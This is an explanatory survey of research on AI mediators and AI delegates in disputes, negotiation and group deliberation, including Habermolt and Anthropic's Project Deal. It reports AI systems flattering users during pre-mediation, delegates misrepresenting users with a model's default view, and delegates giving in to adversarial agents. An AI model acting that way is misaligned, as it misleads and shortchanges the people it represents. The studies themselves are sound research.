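Parties who can't put numbers on their preferences can compare drafts instead, and the Bradley-Terry model can turn their choices into scores. The model determines only the differences between scores, so the mediator has to include "no agreement" among the options the parties compare in order to calculate a gain over the walk-away value.

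### An AI mediator in an angry dispute

People in a dispute may be too angry to look for trades. Hale and Gratch tested whether an AI mediator could help in a simulated dispute over a basketball jersey, with 164 people playing the seller and GPT-4o playing the buyer. In earlier disputes with this scenario, talks typically failed when the seller responded angrily to an angry buyer, but many human buyers never showed anger.

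Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one, and some had none. The human mediators were 50 online workers with no professional training. They and the AI received the same instructions to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible and to step in over personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstandings or impossible demands. After each message, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5 rated the need to intervene from one to ten, and the full-size model stepped in if the rating was above seven. Once the buyer and seller had exchanged eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3 for achieving what they had said they wanted, but nobody got a bonus if the talks failed.

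| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in a walk-away | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

The AI group had the lowest failure rate, but differences this large would often arise by chance (p = .53), so the experiment doesn't show that AI mediation prevents breakdowns. More than half of the disputes in the experiment failed, compared with about one in five in the collection the scenario came from.

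#### Emotion

The clearest difference was in the sellers' emotions. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the emotion in each message on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined score for anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 just before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 just after. It did not fall reliably after human mediators' messages, or in unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in. Compassion and joy rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but the difference between the three conditions was not significant.

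These scores are only partly reliable. When people rated 50 of the same messages, their ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's for anger (0.58) but barely for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

One human-mediated dispute shows why emotion matters. The mediator suggested a refund in exchange for the jersey, and the seller agreed, provided the buyer also removed their review and apologised. The buyer accepted the exchange but wanted the seller's review removed too, and refused to apologise. The seller then said they did not negotiate with such customers, and the buyer walked away from a nearly complete deal.

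#### Joint gains

Hale and Gratch compared the two sides' weights to estimate how much room each dispute left for trade-offs. Their measure is 0 when both sides divide their points in the same proportions and 1 when they care about entirely different issues. It indicates the possible gain only roughly, since the water negotiation would score just 0.08 although the trade raises the total by a fifth.

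In disputes with more room for trade-offs, the two sides' combined score tended to be higher with an AI mediator than with a human one, though the difference narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance (p = .056). The effect was significant for the seller's points (p = .04) but not for the buyer's (p = .16). Because failed talks counted as zero, the AI may have raised scores by helping people find better deals or by preventing more of the promising disputes from ending without a deal.

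The AI suggested trade-offs after 38% of the parties' messages, while human mediators did so after 7%. It intervened only slightly more often overall (7.1 times per dispute, against 6.2), but it usually did several things in one message. In one case it offered a choice between two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise and the seller would remove the review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and both would post neutral updates. A typical suggestion from a human mediator was that both sides "will have to make some compromises". Hale and Gratch think the AI's suggestions may explain the joint gains, but they did not test this.

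Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points, which real parties might not reveal. The sellers' priorities had shifted by the end, and a trade based on old weights can be bad. If the farmers' pumps broke during the talks and their weights flipped to 40 for water and 60 for the fund, the 60/60 deal would be worth 40 to them, less than the even split. Asking the parties for their weights again before they sign would catch this.

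### Preparing each side in private

Many mediators talk to each party separately before bringing them together, to learn what each wants and help them think about what they could concede. Time and cost often prevent this preparation, which is called pre-mediation. In a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, 34% skipped substantive conversations of this kind in civil cases and 61% skipped them in family cases.

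Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, divided this work among four GPT-4o modules. One estimates the person's priorities, emotional state and willingness to cooperate. Another talks with the person, and a third checks each reply before the person sees it. After the conversation, the fourth writes a summary for a human mediator.

In the first experiment, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and the others talked to professional mediators. The AI's error in estimating the students' preferences was 36% lower than the professionals' (0.61 compared with 0.95, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes). Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups.

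The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the professionals. People have less to trade when every issue becomes more important to them, and students rated the three issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI than before (+0.20 on a five-point scale). Students who had talked to a professional rated them as less important (−0.36).

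Checking each message separately did little to prevent this, because a single friendly reply looks harmless. The checker rejected only 2.6% of messages. For a second experiment with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to question vague answers, ask how the roommates might see things, and test whether the student's hopes were realistic. They also made the checker stricter, and it intervened on 22.2% of messages. The affirmation rate fell to 16.8%. The students still became more confident about negotiating, but the rise in their trust in the mediator was no longer statistically significant. Bergen and Kraus do not report whether the students also became more flexible.

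None of the students went on to negotiate, so nobody knows whether more accurate estimates or less flattery would have led to better agreements. The system also can't find a trade-off by itself, because it interacts with only one party and has no information about what the others want.

### Compromise texts for changing coalitions

With more than two parties, a mediator can build agreement by merging small groups into larger ones. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) represent every possible proposal as a point in space. Each participant has an ideal point and prefers proposals closer to it. Everyone starts in a coalition of one. The mediator picks two coalitions that are close together and proposes a compromise near the average of their positions, weighted by coalition size. Members who accept it move to a new coalition, and the mediator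 repeats this until one coalition contains a majority.

Suppose nine representatives are deciding what share of the water the farmers should get, which is currently 10%. Four have united behind 60%, two behind 90% and three behind 20%. The mediator proposes merging the first two coalitions at 70%, their weighted average. All six members accept, since 70% is closer than 10% to what they want, and the process ends. The other three have no say in the merger, and the result is further from their ideal than the current 10%.

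In the example, the four representatives who wanted 60% move to 70% even though they already had a coalition behind exactly 60%. They move because the model compares each proposal with the current rule, not with the position of the person's existing coalition. Briman and colleagues suggest changing this in future work.

To apply the model to text, they used software that converts each sentence into 512 numbers. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old, wrote ten sentences combining two coalitions' positions, and the mediator proposed the one closest to the positions' weighted average. In tests on sentences about global warming, this method reached a majority in about five rounds on average, compared with 7.5 when asking for only one combined sentence and 42 when proposing random sentences. As in the Habermas Machine, writing several drafts and choosing among them worked better than writing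 one.

No people took part in these tests, and GPT-3.5 wrote the simulated participants' ideal sentences. The mediation model assumes that the mediator knows everyone's ideal point and that nobody lies about it. The process sometimes failed to finish within 10,000 rounds when participants strictly followed their own interests and could leave a coalition only if enough fellow members approved.

Averaging positions can also miss good trades. If the farmers and the town each want all the water and all the fund, the midpoint between their positions is the even split, worth 50 to each. A mediator that uses only the distance between positions has no information about which issue each side cares about more, so it would not find the 60/60 deal.

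### Disputes between simulated people

Simulation also lets researchers vary how people behave, which would be hard in a confidential mediation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, generated more than 14,000 mediations from 330 real Chinese civil disputes, with language models playing both the mediator and the parties. When all the parties were told to compete, 11% of mediations succeeded. When they were all told to put the others' interests first, 97% succeeded, but the parties' average satisfaction was 53 out of 100. Parties told to look for solutions that benefited everyone succeeded slightly more often, and their average satisfaction was 61.

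Chen and colleagues call the pattern among the self-sacrificing parties surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. The danger is plausible, since a mediator that counts only acceptances would miss the dissatisfaction. But the simulation is weak evidence for it, because the researchers told the models to neglect their own interests. Satisfaction was also the hardest outcome to measure. Legal experts' ratings of it agreed poorly with the model's (0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the experts agreed no better with one another.

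### A facilitator that learns its own rules

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, recorded 144 groups of three people chatting online with an AI facilitator that followed hand-written instructions for each task. Every group discussed a policy question, chose a charity to receive a donation, and negotiated over real money. In the negotiation, participants had unequal bargaining power and had to form a team and divide the money under rules that prevented an even split.

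A language model then read some of the transcripts, along with participants' ratings and the outcomes, and drew lessons about good and bad interventions. The system turned these lessons into a playbook of human-readable rules. At selected moments in other conversations, the facilitator made one decision using the new playbook and another using the previous version. A judging model compared the two decisions without labels showing which playbook produced each. The system credited or blamed the rules behind each decision, removed the harmful ones, and repeated the process. The facilitator's underlying model never changed.

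The final playbook had 53 rules. In conversations the system had not learned from, the judge preferred decisions made with the playbook to those made with the hand-written instructions 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. Many of the most successful rules were about when to stay quiet, such as during a rapid exchange or after one participant had asked another a question.

The researchers then tried the playbook on 154 new groups. The facilitator spoke about a quarter less often, and participants reported less friction and anger (1.42 on a five-point scale, down from 1.60) and felt slightly more comfortable speaking. Negotiation results did not improve. Groups agreed on a team about as often as before (89.6%, against 90.3%), but agreed on a valid division of the money less often (76.8%, against 84.6%). This drop was not statistically significant (p = .11), though the data don't rule out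 a real one. The playbook had lost an instruction that the shares must be whole numbers, which may partly explain the drop.

Hale and Gratch's mediator often proposed specific terms, while this facilitator usually asked questions because a suggested number might anchor the group's decision. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly. Liu and colleagues compared groups from two separate studies instead of assigning people at random, and participants in the second study began with lower expectations of AI facilitators. Every group had a facilitator, so the experiment can't show whether having one helps. Earlier trials, including one with the charity task, found that AI facilitation rarely improved agreement even though people liked it.

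### AI mediation in practice

Companies already offer AI mediators for small disputes. *Meet Adri*, a column in the American Arbitration Association's Mediation Magazine, describes Dyspute.ai's mediator Adri, which handles conflicts such as withheld deposits and missing refunds. Adri interviews each party privately, then immediately proposes a non-binding settlement. The parties vote on it, give private feedback, and can make counteroffers or vote on revised proposals.

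Each party can see how the other voted. If the farmers accept a draft and the town rejects it, the town learns that the farmers would settle for those terms, so it can hold out for more. Human mediators often keep such votes secret to prevent this.

The first version of Adri, launched in March 2025, had no human involvement, and many testers said they would be more comfortable with some. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) reported the launch of a new version in January. Dyspute.ai now sells it to mediators and mediation organisations, who can follow a case and step in when it stalls. They can see everything, including the interviews and feedback hidden from the other party. The company's founder, Renee Jackson, has so far declined to add estimates of how strong a party's case is, partly because language models tend to be too optimistic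 about everyone's case. Bergen and Kraus found a similar problem. Most of what is publicly known about Adri comes from Jackson, and her pilot programmes had only begun to produce case data when Mediation Magazine interviewed her.

A British service, Simply Resolved, charges each party £25 to use a chatbot called Molly, according to Legal Futures' *Mediation platform offers warring parties £25 chatbot service*. If the chatbot fails, the parties can see a human mediator within two weeks.

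The American Arbitration Association has mostly used AI for the work around mediation. In May 2026 it launched a tool that drafts the agreement to enter mediation (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Another tool, announced in *AAA Expands Mediation Services With Launch of AI-Powered Mediator Search Tool*, helps parties find a human mediator. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, a court programme tries to settle credit card debt cases before they return to the normal docket. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Scaling Court Diversion*, AI reviews the documents to help staff check whether cases qualify. A companion article, *Scaling Court Diversion Tools*, reports that 128 of 420 eligible cases ended in a settlement between January and August 2024. That figure covers the whole programme and doesn't measure the AI's contribution.

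The association also offers an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes that rely only on documents. It drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to review. As of March 2026 it had not produced an award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

Some practitioners doubt that AI should mediate without human supervision. *AI Mediation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, argues that generative AI is poorly equipped to help people cope with strong emotions. Hale and Gratch's results suggest otherwise, but their human mediators were novices and the anger came from a role-play about a jersey. The designers of NextLevel, another mediation product, decided that chatbots should not make decisions in mediation.

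## AI delegates that speak for absent parties

The Habermas Machine needs people to attend and spend about 15 minutes on each question, and a faster mediator does little to shorten that. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a tenant committee that decides on a rent increase while the affected tenants are absent and find out afterwards. An AI delegate could give those tenants a say, and even an imperfect one might be an improvement, since they now have none. But a delegate that misrepresents someone can be worse than having none, because everyone else will think that person has been heard.

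### From an interview to a position

Habermolt is a public website where AI delegates discuss political and social questions for their users (Low, Duys and colleagues, *HABERMOLT*, 2026). A chatbot interviews the user and saves what seems worth keeping to a free-text profile, called the agent's memory. The user also sets a "heartbeat", which determines how often the delegate looks for new discussions. At each heartbeat, the delegate joins the discussions for which it judges the profile sufficient.

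The delegate then writes an opinion of two to four sentences, using only the profile. It is instructed not to hedge, and to say it has no clear position if the profile doesn't indicate one. Next it reads everyone's opinions, adds a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is missing, and ranks all the candidates. The Schulze method picks the winner from these rankings. The user may not know that any of this has happened. Users can also send their delegate to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews them about that topic.

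Discussions have no rounds, and the site recalculates the winner whenever something changes. When a new candidate arrives, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until each delegate returns to adjust it. Until then, the outcome partly depends on placements that no person or delegate chose.

Delegates that bargain can also start from an interview. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic's Claude model interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their delegate should negotiate. The answers became the delegate's instructions. The delegates then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

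### A test of faithful representation

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose judging a delegate by its effect on the group. A delegate is faithful if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the represented person taking part. The delegate doesn't have to copy the person's style, but even a small error matters if it changes the outcome.

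In the first vote among nine representatives, draft A beat draft B by 5 to 4 because both representatives who put C first preferred A to B. Suppose a delegate replaces one of these two and reports C, B, A instead of C, A, B. B now beats A by 5 to 4 and wins, so the delegate fails the test even though it got its owner's first choice right. If a delegate for one of B's supporters reports B, C, A instead of B, A, C, it also swaps its owner's second and third choices, but A still wins.

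The second delegate was lucky, and a different voting rule could expose its mistake. If each first choice earned two points and each second choice one, A would beat B by 12 to 11 on the true rankings but only tie on the delegate's version. Jarrett and colleagues therefore define the gap between people and their delegates over a whole set of procedures:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{\tau,\,Q}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

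Here $\pi^*$ is how the people themselves would behave, $\tilde{\pi}$ is how the group behaves when delegates replace some or all of them, and $\tau$ is the decision procedure. The behaviour and the procedure produce an outcome $\omega$, and $Q$ is the value of that outcome to each party. $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the average values under $\pi^*$ and $\tilde{\pi}$, and the formula takes the worst case. The gap would be zero for perfect delegates.

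The researchers tested the idea on 1,662 discussions from the Habermas Machine research, with 2,290 participants. Their delegates wrote only the critiques of the first draft. The mediator then revised the draft using either the real critiques or the delegates' versions, and a preference predictor estimated how much each participant would agree with the result. Delegates without special training lowered predicted agreement considerably, while those trained on real critiques lowered it little or not at all.

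This is encouraging, but the task was fairly easy. The participants had already written their opinions on the question, so the delegate only had to work out where the draft fell short of them, whereas a delegate for an absent party also has to produce the opinion. The researchers also used the predictor instead of human judgement. Replacing only one participant was an especially weak test, because the mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques. If the mediator ignores an objection, the outcome is the same whether or not the delegate raises it.

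The most useful information about a person was what they had written on other questions, and delegates that had only demographic information, such as age, region and party, did much worse. Model size also mattered. When one participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad, the smaller trained delegate only agreed with the draft, while the larger one repeated the worry. Jarrett and colleagues intend these delegates for simulations that help designers improve a procedure, and don't recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

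### Habermolt in use

By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Checking whether its delegates changed the outcomes would have required the users to take part as well, so Low and colleagues looked for indirect signs of misrepresentation.

The 766 opinions that delegates wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. The 33 opinions that followed a topic interview were more varied, with an average of 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all the delegates had substantial profiles. Opinions from delegates with longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.15).

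One explanation is that the model's default view of a topic replaces what it knows about the user. Users who run their own agents can choose a different model, but the 107 opinions from such agents were just as similar (0.747), so the cause is probably not a quirk of one model. The comparison with topic interviews is less certain because it rests on 33 opinions, and people who sit through an interview may already have more distinctive views. Varied opinions can also misrepresent users, and nobody asked the users to rate how accurate each opinion was.

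#### Corrections

Users can edit everything their delegate produces, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never checked. The email is also unlikely to reveal mistakes in a user's stored profile, because a model chooses which contribution to show by comparing it with that profile.

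In the few corrections, some users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure, and others added a consideration the delegate had left out. One user complained about not understanding the opinion at all and asked for simpler language. Asking the delegate to rewrite the text didn't always work. When a user objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the delegate conceded the point but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

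Correcting the profile changes only the opinions the delegate gives afterward. Earlier opinions still count unless the user finds and edits each one, so users with the most active delegates have the most to correct.

#### Ten ways to produce a group statement

Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's procedure with nine alternatives, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the resulting texts.

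To measure representativeness, the judges read each delegate's profile and opinion and decided whether a text suited the delegate better than a baseline. The researchers discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the two texts. To measure actionability, the judges rated how close each text came to a usable policy. A text that states only a principle gets 1, one that names an actor, an action and a binding detail such as a deadline gets 4, and one that reads like legislation gets 5. Each cell in the table gives GPT's score first and Claude's second.

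| How the text was produced | Representative (0–1) | Actionable (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| One model call (the baseline) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model call, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model call, told to find a strongly held position | 0.42 / 0.71 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Habermolt: delegates write and rank, Schulze method | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, Bradley-Terry model | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
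| System writes varied drafts, delegates rank | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| System writes strong positions, delegates rank | 0.14 / 0.23 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Drafts based on each delegate's own opinion, delegates rank | 0.20 / 0.37 | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| Same drafts, model picks the most acceptable of the top three | 0.23 / 0.42 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Same drafts, model picks the most disagreeable | 0.13 / 0.11 | 1.9 / 1.2 |

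Habermolt's own procedure produced the most representative texts, and a single model call with instructions to be specific produced the most actionable ones. Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability conflict. Some delegates will reject the position in a text that names an actor and a deadline, but keeping to what the delegates share tends to make the text generic.

How serious this conflict is depends on which judge's scores are used. GPT scored the specific text much lower than Habermolt's on representativeness (0.26 against 0.62). Claude scored it nearly as high (0.87 against 0.93) and far higher on actionability, which would make it the better choice for most purposes. The experiment covered ten deliberations and had no human ratings, so we can't tell from it which judge is right.

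Both judges also measured how well a text fitted the delegates' profiles and opinions, not whether the users would endorse it. If the delegates fall back on a model's default view, a generic text will fit them well because it matches that default rather than the users' own views.

Low and colleagues expected problems from letting delegates write the candidate statements they then vote on, since a delegate might write to win instead of to represent its user. The comparison showed no sign of this, as all five methods that used other drafts scored lower on representativeness. Changing the aggregation rule from the Schulze method to a Bradley-Terry model changed the scores only slightly.

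### How delegates tilt an outcome without a lie

Owners can be honest and still get a distorted result. Suppose the two representatives who put C first tell their delegates only that they want C, and the model has to fill in the rest of the ranking. If the model favours B over A, both delegates report the ranking C, B, A, and B beats A by 6 to 3. Human representatives would also make mistakes, but theirs might cancel out, while delegates that share a model are likely to err in the same direction.

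Delegates may also give in to other agents. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested delegates that gather other agents' views before making a final decision. Accuracy fell when more of those agents were adversaries, when they were more capable, and when their arguments were longer. Arguments that stressed credibility or logic could also sway the delegate. These tasks had correct answers, so the results may not apply to preferences, where a delegate can consult its owner's profile. Habermolt reduces this risk somewhat because each delegate writes its opinion from the profile before reading the other delegates' opinions.

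#### A stronger model on the other side

In Project Deal, Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Employees exchanged goods based on the deals from only one market, an all-Opus one, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

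Opus delegates completed about two more deals per person than Haiku delegates. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Those differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus delegate sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku delegate sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The employees didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

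A disadvantage like this is hard to notice because a weak deal can still leave a party better off. In the water negotiation, a skilled delegate for the farmers might secure the deal worth 66 points to them and 51 to the town. The town would do slightly better than with an even split, and might never learn that a 60/60 deal was available. Project Deal involved volunteers from one company, small sums and little competition, so the size of the gap could be very different elsewhere.

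#### Different instructions for the same model

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions given to negotiating agents but ran them all on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write the prompts. Every agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

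The researchers used another model to score how much warmth (friendliness and empathy) each prompt called for. Warm agents reached more deals, and in the lease and job negotiations, where the sides could trade concessions, they earned more points overall. But when agents reached a deal, warm ones got less out of it and dominant ones got more. An owner who asks for a friendly delegate is therefore less likely to end up without a deal, but may get worse terms.

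In Project Deal, telling a delegate to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Anthropic's models may have been less sensitive to such instructions, or the sample of 69 people may have been too small to show an effect that was found across 120,000 negotiations elsewhere.

### Advisors, coaches and delegates

A party could keep the final decision and use AI only for advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI help among 243 people in groups of three. Each group played three games, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. One game offered an advisor, which suggested a move that players could edit; another offered a coach, which commented on a move they had drafted; and the third offered a delegate, which moved for them and could not be overruled. All three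 ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided on each turn whether to use the help on offer.

The players preferred to stay in control. When asked which AI they would use in another game, 44% picked the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI.

Groups with access to a delegate did best. Groups without AI, from an earlier study, had achieved 54% of the maximum possible gains. Access to a delegate raised that by about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the coach and 1 for the advisor. The paper's abstract describes the delegate's effect as significant, but it is not significant after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons (p = .033 before, .10 after).

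Zhu and colleagues think the delegate did better because people weakened the AI's proposals in the other games. Players changed 29% of the advisor's proposed trades, more often making them smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, they kept their original answer to an offer 96% of the time. But this doesn't explain all the results. Completed AI-assisted trades were nearly as numerous and valuable in the advisor games as in the delegate games. The larger difference was in the trades people proposed on their own, which were worth more in the delegate games. Good offers from delegates may have improved everyone else's, or the better players may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was to give up control.

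The delegates did not seem to exploit anyone. In games where a delegate was available, players who never used it for proposals earned slightly more than those who did. But all the players in a game had access to the same model, so the experiment does not show what happens when one side has a better one.

### Interviews, corrections and limits on authority

Better design can address several of these objections. Topic interviews are the most direct remedy for generic opinions, but they take some of the time that delegates are supposed to save. A delegate could save time by asking questions only when the person's profile contains too little information. However, Habermolt's delegates already check for this before joining a discussion, and 36 of them still opened with the same phrase.

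Making corrections easier would also help. Low and colleagues suggest prompting users for corrections while they are already on the site, and contacting them sooner when the risk of misrepresentation is high. They would divide the profile into separate entries and record which opinions each entry influenced, so that a user who corrected an entry could find every past opinion that relied on it. The site currently can't distinguish a delegate's mistake from a change in the user's views, but it could ask the user which had occurred.

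Limits on authority matter most when a delegate can make commitments on its owner's behalf. Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window, in which the delegate's decision takes effect after a set period unless the owner objects. If owners respond as rarely as Habermolt's users do, their silence would be treated as consent. Requiring approval would avoid this, but then a delegate whose owner never replied would have no influence on the outcome.

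Owners can set limits for their bargaining delegates that apply without the owner's attention. The town could forbid its delegate to accept any deal worth less than 55 points. That would rule out the deal that gives the town 51 points but still allow the 60/60 trade. To choose a sensible limit, however, the town has to know roughly what a good deal looks like before the talks begin.

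## How the legitimacy of a mediated agreement is judged

An agreement is legitimate if the people it binds have good reason to accept it, including those who wanted something else. A town that accepts 51 points when 60 were available has agreed to the deal, but its residents may ask why they should respect it. Legitimacy depends on whether the right people took part, whether the procedure treated them properly, and whether the result is acceptable. Each of these needs its own measures. For example, if only large landowners speak for the farmers, even a flawless procedure can produce a deal that small farmers have good reason to reject.

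### Who took part

People usually judge the legitimacy of a public consultation by its representativeness, meaning how closely the participants match the population in characteristics such as age, gender, region and education. With an AI mediator, it also matters whose reactions the model was trained on. Tessler and colleagues report that people over 65 were underrepresented among the participants whose reactions were used to train the Habermas Machine. The system worked equally well with a sample that mirrored the UK population, but Tessler and colleagues still want it tested separately with particular groups.

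A representative sample doesn't make an agreement legitimate if the population it is drawn from leaves out people the agreement affects. The farmers and the town may each send delegates who speak faithfully for their own side, while a village downstream has no seat at the talks. Inviting everyone would include the village, but large groups find it hard to discuss anything carefully. Landemore, in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, treats deliberation and mass participation as two conditions of democratic legitimacy that are in tension.

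Using AI may also change who is willing to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an organised discussion, such as checking facts, summarising arguments or translating. Three tasks, chosen at random, were described as done by AI and the other three as done by humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part. They were less interested when AI did the task, which the researchers call an AI penalty. The penalty was smaller among people who thought AI benefits society or who tended to attribute human qualities to it, and larger among those who saw it as risky.

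This divide does not follow education or the other familiar inequalities in political participation, so the usual quotas would not correct it. If half of a district's residents distrust AI, and this makes them half as likely as the others to accept an invitation, they would be only a third of the participants, even if the group matched the district on age and education. The result would be badly skewed on a question such as whether schools should use AI.

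### How the procedure treated them

Most of the evidence about fair treatment comes from asking people how they felt. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's respondents also rated each task on five statements, including whether it would ensure a fair discussion and whether it would make it hard for people like them to be heard. They again rated AI lower than humans.

People who have used such systems are more positive. In surveys after the Habermas Machine experiments, participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Tessler and colleagues also cite a study of an online discussion platform at Stanford, where people rated AI-facilitated discussions as highly as human-led ones on several measures. Experience may have reassured them, or the most sceptical people may never have signed up. The German respondents reacted to short descriptions,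 and attitudes to AI may have changed since early 2025.

Feeling fairly treated is also weak evidence of fair treatment. In Anthropic's market, employees with the weaker delegate got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra worries that people may examine a machine's statements less critically if they believe them to be neutral. A high score for impartiality could then reflect a lack of scrutiny.

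A more demanding measure is whether participants can trace and contest how the system used their contributions. The Habermas Machine let people criticise the draft as a whole but did not show them which opinions had led to which clause. Even where people can object to a clause, a low number of objections is hard to interpret, as was the low number of corrections on Habermolt.

### Whether the result is acceptable

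The usual measure of the result is endorsement, meaning that people approved of the text when they read it. Endorsement doesn't show that they understood what the text would commit them to, or that they would have chosen it over options they never saw. It also provides little evidence of losers' consent, political scientists' term for the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept a decision as fair.

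In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen losers' consent, the willingness of people to accept decisions they disagree with. An AI interviewer asked people about their personal experiences with a policy issue, and an interactive display showed these experiences alongside the predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants in the randomised experiment encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, reported more trust, and felt they understood other people's perspectives better.

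This suggests that people care about more than winning. It also shows that an organiser can make a decision seem more legitimate without giving anyone more of what they asked for. That is welcome if the decision is good, but the same display might also make people more accepting of a bad decision.

Compliance, meaning whether the parties later do what they agreed to, is the measure that depends least on opinion. The deliberation experiments described so far ended with ratings or votes, so they provide no evidence about compliance. Tessler and colleagues consider it an open question whether people need to build trust in one another for an agreement to last, which is hard when they never meet. Even perfect compliance would not show that an agreement is legitimate. If the farmers have their well, the town may keep to a deal worth 33.75 points because it would otherwise get nothing.

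### The dispute over endorsement

Relying on endorsement is most justified when people have had a chance to criticize the text. The Habermas Machine's participants gave their criticism in private, so they had little reason to be polite. If most of them approve of a text after that, it is good evidence that they have found something in common.

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces, whether it includes everyone's moral views, and what idea of rationality is built into it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads Volpe as arguing that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as communicative autonomy. On this reading, people deliberate for themselves by giving and answering reasons, and they lose that autonomy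 when they cannot contest how a system represents them, even if the final text is rated highly.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the design contains political choices its developers treat as neutral. The developers made agreement the system's goal and judge it by its efficiency, fairness and scalability. Participants always work alone, and they only write opinions and evaluate texts. A language model wrote the questions based on the developers' examples, and the developers removed questions they thought might provoke offensive comments.

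Palomo Hernández compares this with two requirements from Habermas's own work. Reflexivity means people can challenge anything, including the procedure itself. Fallibility means every outcome remains open to dispute. Habermas thought that people in a discussion must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their views. But he did not think a discussion that ended in disagreement had failed, and in 2022 he described consensus as "unattainable".

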